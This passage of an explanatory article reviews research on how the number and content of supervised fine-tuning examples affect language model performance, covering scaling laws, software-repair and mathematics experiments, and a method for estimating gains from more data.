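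Each example adds at most one direction to those that fine-tuning can overwrite. In a space of 400 dimensions, 100 examples can overwrite at most 100 directions, while 400 examples can overwrite all 400, including those the model already handled well.

Overwriting does harm only if the examples represent a direction in the wrong proportion. Consider a single direction in which the inputs have variance $s$ at test time and $a$ in the fine-tuning data. With many examples and long prompts, the squared error in that direction approaches

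$$\left(1 - \frac{\eta s}{a}\right)^2.$$

Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.2, $s$ is 1, and the pretrained model makes almost no error in this direction. If $a$ is 0.2, the fine-tuned model makes no error either. If $a$ is only 0.1, its prediction is twice as large as it should be and the error is 1. So unsuitable content causes the harm, and the quantity of data determines how much of the pretrained solution the model loses.

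In simulations with this kind of interference, the error first fell as the number of examples grew, then rose to a peak when there were as many examples as dimensions, and then fell again. This peak is a familiar effect in linear regression. With strong interference, the error never returned to its earlier minimum, so a small dataset was best.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax function, and only certain blocks of its weights can change.
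- The inputs and hidden weights follow normal distributions.
- Pretraining uses unlimited data.
- Fine-tuning continues until it reaches the solution above.

Javanmard and colleagues also trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters on the same artificial task. The error again fell and then rose as they added examples. Each fine-tuning run took 100 steps, so longer training can't explain the rise, and examples in larger datasets were repeated less often. This experiment isolates the effect of dataset size better than the Fudan experiment, but it doesn't show whether the best size for a real language model would be a thousand examples or a hundred million.

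### Early stopping from a pretrained start

The other theory, in Sun and Raskutti's *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (2026), addresses why a few epochs are usually enough for a pretrained model. It starts from a trained transformer, whereas Shen and colleagues' analysis of the best stopping time started from a linear model with all its parameters at zero.

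The theory assumes that the network is extremely wide. Each parameter then moves so little in fine-tuning that the new model is almost a linear correction to the old one:

$$f_{\text{fine-tuned}} \approx f_{\text{pretrained}} + \nabla_\theta f_{\text{pretrained}} \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

The approximation improves as the network gets wider. Sun and Raskutti also assume that the network predicts a single number, that the data are bounded, that the training labels contain independent random errors, and that a correction of this form can turn the pretrained model into the right one. As in Shen and colleagues' analysis, training that goes on too long fits the random errors.

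They prove that, with high probability, the squared error of a model stopped at the right time is at most proportional to

$$N^{-1/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. Sixteen times as many examples reduce this upper limit to a quarter. An upper limit doesn't guarantee that every extra example helps, and real models generate text rather than a single number. Even so, the theorem gives no support to the step from early stopping to a small dataset, since the limit keeps falling as the dataset grows.

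The two theories are compatible because they measure different things. Sun and Raskutti consider only the error on the new task. Javanmard and colleagues also include directions the model had already mastered, so in their analysis a larger dataset can improve the new skill while damaging old ones.

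## Evidence that more examples keep helping

In several experiments, the benefit of extra fine-tuning data shrinks steadily without reaching zero. In such cases, a developer who stops at a few thousand examples gets the large early gains but misses many smaller later ones. How much those later gains matter depends on the task, what the base model already knows and what the extra examples contain.

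### A power law for fine-tuning data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured this pattern on an unusually large scale. (This team works at Google and is not the group that studied interactions.) They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on English-to-German translation, English-to-Chinese translation or news summarization, with up to 25 million examples. The loss on test examples closely followed

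$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $X$ is another quantity such as model size, and $A$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are constants fitted to the results. $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the dataset became. The other term is the reducible loss, and doubling $D$ multiplies it by $2^{-\beta}$.

As an illustration, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Each doubling then removes about 7% of the reducible loss, because $2^{-0.1}$ is 0.933. If 1,000 examples leave a reducible loss of 1.00, larger datasets leave these amounts:

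| Examples | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

Increasing the number of examples a thousandfold halves the reducible loss. The first 9,000 extra examples lower it by 0.21 and the last 900,000 by 0.13. The later examples each help far less on average, but the loss never stops falling.

The exponents that the Google team found lie on both sides of 0.1:

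| Task | $\beta$, full fine-tuning | Cut per doubling | $\beta$, LoRA | Cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.15 | 9.9% | 0.081 | 5.5% |
| English to Chinese | 0.14 | 9.2% | 0.025 | 1.7% |
| Summarization | 0.087 | 5.9% | 0.03 | 2.1% |

Extra data seems to help LoRA less, which matters because the interaction study used LoRA in every run. However, the percentages for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable. For summarization, the fitted floor $E$ is 0.98 with full fine-tuning and 0.2 with LoRA, so the LoRA percentage applies to a larger reducible loss. The LoRA fits also use 8,000–100,000 examples, while most of the full fine-tuning fits use 100,000 or more.

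Unlike most comparisons of dataset size, this experiment let a small dataset repeat for as long as repetition lowered the validation loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs, within a limit of 200,000 or 300,000 steps, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate validation examples. Larger datasets still did better, even with this early stopping. The results cover only translation and summarization, though, and the researchers caution that the law may not apply to more open-ended tasks.

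### Fresh examples for business tasks

O'Neill and colleagues also found that more examples helped, on a much smaller scale. They used LoRA to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples from their leasing and security tasks, for one epoch each. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered validation loss in all six combinations of model and task, by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security. The percentage reduction on each task was nearly the same at all three model sizes.

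If the loss could fall to zero, these reductions would correspond to exponents of about 0.20 and 0.08, and if it has a floor above zero, the exponents would be larger. So LoRA doesn't always produce the very small exponents in the right half of the table above. O'Neill and colleagues used a rank of 64, while the Google study used a default of 4. But the Google team found that raising the rank made little difference, so the tasks may matter more.

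Tripling the examples in a one-epoch run also triples the number of steps. But with the number of presentations held equal, replacing repeats with fresh examples still lowered the loss by 16% on average, so variety helped beyond the effect of extra training. The one-epoch scaling experiment measured only loss, so customers can't tell from it how much better the answers would be.

### Software repair and the meaning of 60,000 samples

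A much larger gain comes from training models to repair software. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on records of stronger models solving programming issues. Each record, called a trajectory, contains the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. They evaluated the fine-tuned model on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from Python projects. A repair counts only if the changed program passes all the relevant tests.

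The model resolved 6.2% of the issues before fine-tuning and 57.8% after training on 60,000 samples. The increase was roughly logarithmic and levelled off beyond 48,000 samples. The average number of turns the model took per issue also fell, from about 115 to 94.

The 60,000 samples probably include repeats, although Song and colleagues don't explain the count. The two teacher models produced only 52,845 successful trajectories in total, and filtering left 12,567 for SFT. Five epochs on those make 62,835 presentations. The results therefore don't show that 48,000 different examples are about enough for this task.

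If that reading is right, the curve levelled off during the fourth pass over one dataset. That would show that further repetition had stopped helping, but not whether 12,000 new trajectories would help. With batches of 256, the whole run would have taken only about 245 steps. The useful stage would therefore have been short in steps, but it would have included several passes over some very long examples.

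The choice of trajectories mattered too. When Song and colleagues removed training issues that the teacher models always or never solved, the trained model resolved 57.8% of the test issues, compared with 54.2% without this filtering. With 500 test issues, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so some of the difference could be luck.

### Mathematics, from 1,000 to 889,000 examples

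The clearest evidence for very large datasets comes from Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned base models on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on 2,157 mathematics problems. These are the best average scores after SFT alone:

| Distinct examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
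|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 74.1 | 24.2 |
| 102,000 | 75.7 | 53.6 |
| 889,000 | 77.7 | 67.7 |

For Qwen, the first 1,000 examples produced 88% of the improvement that 889,000 produced, but for Llama they produced only 34%. Someone who tested only one of these models might therefore misjudge whether a small dataset is nearly enough for the other.

This fits the view that SFT needs few examples to draw out existing ability and many to build new ability. The untuned Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, while the Llama model could solve almost none. Reinforcement learning without SFT had very few correct Llama attempts to reward, and it raised the model's score only from 2.1 to 3.0. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

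The 1,000-example scores may be somewhat too low. Responses in that dataset averaged 9,884 tokens, but the test cut answers off at 8,192, so a model that had learned to write answers as long as its training examples would often be cut off before finishing. The step counts and compute figures also suggest that training made only about five passes over the 1,000 examples, and in other experiments many more passes have helped models learn to finish long answers.

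Ding and colleagues also estimated how far reinforcement learning could take each fine-tuned Qwen model. They fitted its score to a curve that, leaving out a small correction, is

$$P(x) = P_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{SFT}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}.$$

$P_{\text{SFT}}$ is the score after SFT, and $x$ is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning. $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises, and $C$ is the computation needed for half of the eventual gain. As $x$ grows, the score approaches the limit $A$. The highest fitted limits for datasets of typical difficulty rose with the number of examples:

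| Distinct examples | Highest fitted limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.3 |
| 102,000 | 79.7 |
| 220,000 | 82.6 |
| 440,000 | 82.8 |
| 889,000 | 84.0 |

A Qwen model that went straight to reinforcement learning also had a fitted limit of 77.3. By this measure, the 1,000 examples gave the model a faster start but didn't raise the level it could eventually reach. (The detailed results put the limit for 1,000 examples at 77.0, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

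These limits are extrapolations, and they vary between checkpoints, from 80.1 to 84.0 for the 889,000-example dataset. Taking the highest value also favours this dataset, because it had 12 checkpoints and the two smallest datasets had five each. Averaging over all checkpoints is fairer and gives the same order, with 76.5 for 1,000 examples, 78.2 for 102,000 and 82.3 for 889,000.

On the largest dataset, SFT kept improving Qwen's score well beyond 1,000 steps, from 73.0 at step 1,080 to 77.7 at step 10,800. The batches appear to have contained about 512 examples, so the model had trained on less than two thirds of the dataset by step 1,080 and had gone through it about six times by step 10,800. The gain probably came from both new examples and repetition.

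### Gains on the task and losses elsewhere

Fine-tuning on more examples of one task can still make a model worse at others. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model from scratch, then fine-tuned copies of it on 50,000 to 400,000 mathematics examples for one epoch each. Mathematics scores rose throughout that range, but scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as predicting what a program will do or answering questions about tables, fluctuated and sometimes fell.

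Repeating examples had a similar effect. With 100,000 examples, mathematics scores levelled off at about eight epochs, while the other scores peaked at two to four and then declined. Fresh examples didn't fully prevent this decline, so repetition wasn't the only cause of the specialization. Similarly, the Google team found that after full fine-tuning, its models were generally worse at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and larger fine-tuning datasets often made this worse.

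Yet Ding and colleagues saw large gains outside mathematics. During SFT on 889,000 examples, the Qwen model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by about 30 points to 57%. The training data may explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1's long solutions show how to check and revise an argument, which is also useful in science, whereas the examples used for *EvoLM* came from older collections of mathematics questions and answers. The Qwen model was also much more capable to begin with. The small *EvoLM* model solved only about 13% of the mathematics problems after training on 100,000 examples, before any reinforcement learning.

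The studies also disagree about how the number of SFT examples affects the gain from later reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues found a smaller gain after SFT on more examples. Ding and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning could add 7.3 points on average after SFT on 889,000 examples, compared with 4.9 after 1,000 and 3.6 after 102,000. In their measurements, reinforcement learning also raised Llama's score more after SFT on the largest dataset (from 67.7 to 70.4) than on the smallest (from 24.2 to 25.0).

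A developer would usually care more about the final score than about how much reinforcement learning adds. A model that has learned more from SFT may gain less from reinforcement learning and still finish ahead. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen for longer on the same large dataset, the possible gain from reinforcement learning fell from 13.4 points at step 360 to 6.7 at step 7,200, but the fitted limit rose from 82.5 to 84.0.

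### Why counting examples gives conflicting answers

Researchers disagree about dataset size partly because they are comparing different kinds of improvement. Ratings of chat answers depend partly on style, which a model can learn from a small set of examples such as LIMA's. A mathematics answer or a software repair, however, has to be correct.

The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much training text a dataset contains. Among O'Neill and colleagues' four business datasets, the longest average response was 18 to 23 times the length of the shortest, depending on the tokenizer. A single trajectory for *SWE-Master* could contain up to 80,000 tokens, so a thousand of them could contain more training text than a million emotion labels.

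The mathematics datasets show how much this can matter. Besides the sets of typical difficulty, Ding and colleagues made an easy set and a hard set of 102,000 examples each. Multiplying the number of examples by the average response length gives the approximate amount of response text in each dataset:

| Dataset | Tokens per response | Total response tokens | Highest fitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
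| 1,000 selected | 9,884 | 10 million | 77.3 |
| 102,000 easy | 2,253 | 230 million | 78.8 |
| 102,000 typical | 3,673 | 375 million | 79.7 |
| 220,000 typical | 3,674 | 808 million | 82.6 |
| 102,000 hard | 8,532 | 870 million | 82.8 |
| 440,000 typical | 3,671 | 1.6 billion | 82.8 |
| 889,000 typical | 3,693 | 3.3 billion | 84.0 |

The limit never falls as the number of tokens rises. The 102,000 hard examples have the same limit as 440,000 typical ones, although the hard set's figure of 82.8 comes from one unusually good checkpoint and its average is 79.5. Ding and colleagues attribute the hard set's advantage to difficulty, but length could explain it equally well, because harder problems have longer solutions. Comparing hard and easy datasets with the same total number of tokens could separate the two explanations.

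Conclusions about dataset size can also depend on whether researchers measure validation loss or task performance, especially when each run lasts only one epoch. One pass over a large set of long reasoning traces can do worse than several passes over a small part of it, as in the experiment with about 2,500 and 20,480 traces. A one-epoch comparison may therefore underestimate how much a large dataset can help on such tasks. To compare datasets fairly, researchers have to find a good number of epochs for each one.

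When they do this, a lower loss can indicate that one dataset is better than another. For Qwen, the lowest validation loss during SFT had a correlation of −0.92 with the highest fitted limit across the mathematics datasets. In the Google study, loss also tracked the quality of translations and summaries in most settings. The lowest loss from each run mostly excludes the effect of growing overconfidence, so these results are consistent with the finding that validation loss is a bad guide to choosing a checkpoint.

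### Coverage and depth

The content of the extra examples can matter more than their number. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) held the dataset size at 20,000 and varied coverage (the range of requests in the dataset) and depth (how much a model can learn from each example).

To measure coverage, they converted instructions from a collection of about 2 million into numerical representations of their meaning. They placed these on a two-dimensional map, divided it into a grid of 500 by 500 cells, and counted the cells that contained more than one instruction from the dataset. For depth, they compared the loss on an example before and after fine-tuning a model on a separate sample of the collection:

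$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{loss before} - \text{loss after}}{\text{response tokens}} \times \text{number of skills}.$$

An automatic tagging system supplied the number of skills. Some subjects naturally have higher losses than others, so the researchers ranked each example's depth only against other examples in the same part of the map.

They then trained Llama-3-8B on 36 datasets that differed in coverage and depth. Together, the two properties explained more than 70% of the variation in validation loss, and higher values of both went with lower loss. Every dataset had the same number of examples, so the number of examples can't explain any of this variation.

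The validation examples came at random from the same collection as the training examples, which gave an advantage to datasets that covered more of it. The measure of depth is also calculated from loss and then used to predict loss. The result shows that datasets of equal size can differ greatly in value, but it doesn't establish that coverage and depth predict performance on real tasks.

Coverage suggests a simple reason why returns might follow a power law. Suppose that the $k$-th most common kind of request has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and that a model needs one example to learn each kind. After $n$ random examples, it has probably seen the kinds with a frequency above about $1/n$. The share of future requests that belong to unseen kinds is then roughly proportional to

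$$n^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

When $a$ is 0.11, the exponent is 0.1, as in the earlier illustration. More examples always help because there are always rarer kinds of request to cover.

More examples stop helping sooner on a narrow task. If a task consists of 10,000 equally common kinds of request, 10,000 random examples cover about 63% of them and 50,000 cover more than 99%. After that, more examples add almost nothing. A dataset for a general assistant probably resembles the first case, and one for labelling emotions may be closer to the second. Adding near-copies of common requests doesn't help in either case.

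Some examples may also fail to teach the model what they contain. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models after SFT on their own training examples, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples counted as unlearned, which by default meant the model chose the wrong option in all five attempts. Some of these failures could come from the change of format, since the models had been trained on free-form answers.

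Xue and colleagues identify several causes, including missing background knowledge, contradictions between examples and too little training on rare patterns. More examples could help with rare patterns but would not resolve contradictions, and a larger dataset from the same source might contain more of them. The number of distinct examples can therefore overstate how much useful material a dataset contains.

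### How much data developers use

Developers of general assistants now use far more data than the experiments that support small datasets did. The open instruction set for Olmo 3 contains more than 2 million examples, and the packed sequences in NVIDIA's first SFT stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra could hold up to 60 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for the SFT stage of InstructGPT.

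This practice is only weak evidence that all the data is necessary. Developers rarely publish results for half as much data, and they may keep data mainly because they already have it. But a general assistant has to handle many kinds of request, and even a modest number of examples for each adds up to a large dataset.

Fine-tuning also costs little compared with pretraining. A developer who has already paid for pretraining may reasonably double the SFT dataset for a small improvement if the new examples are cheap to produce. The same improvement may not be worth the money for a company that pays lawyers or doctors to write each response.

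### Estimating the value of more data

Someone with 20,000 examples can test directly whether more data helps by training on nested subsets of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Every run should start from the same model and have its own complete learning-rate schedule. It is best to try several numbers of epochs at each size, because a small dataset may need more passes. If every run uses the same number of epochs, the four smaller runs together take slightly less compute than the largest one.

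If the results follow a power law, the gain from each doubling is a constant fraction of the gain before it:

$$\frac{L_2 - L_3}{L_1 - L_2} = 2^{-\beta},$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the losses for three datasets, each twice as large as the last. This gives an estimate of the next gain without requiring the floor $E$. Suppose the losses for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples are 0.600, 0.560 and 0.528. The two gains are 0.040 and 0.032, so the second is 80% of the first. The next doubling should lower the loss by about 0.026, to 0.502.

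Such estimates are sensitive to small errors. If the middle loss had been 0.564, both gains and the predicted next gain would be 0.036. If it had been 0.556, the predicted gain would be only 0.018. Estimates of the final floor vary even more. With the original numbers, unlimited data would lower the loss by another 0.128. With a middle loss of 0.556, it would lower the loss by only 0.049, and with 0.564 the curve shows no sign of a floor. Predicting the gain from one more doubling is therefore safer than predicting the gain from ten.

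More measurements make the prediction more reliable. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the safe minimum for fitting this kind of curve at about five dataset sizes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues averaged three runs on different random subsets, fitted the curve without the largest datasets and checked its predictions against the results for those datasets. A practitioner can run the same check by fitting the curve to results from up to 10,000 examples and predicting the result for 20,000. If the prediction is wrong, there is little reason to trust the curve at 40,000.

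Loss is convenient for this purpose because it changes smoothly, but the decision should depend on task performance, measured on enough questions to detect a small gain. Practitioners should also measure abilities outside the task, which may decline while the main score rises.

The forecast applies only to more data of the same kind. If the 20,000 examples are all routine support requests, the curve can't show what 500 examples of billing disputes would add. A practitioner can test that by replacing 500 of the routine examples with billing disputes. If the score on billing disputes rises without much loss elsewhere, money for new examples is better spent on missing kinds of request than on another 20,000 routine ones.
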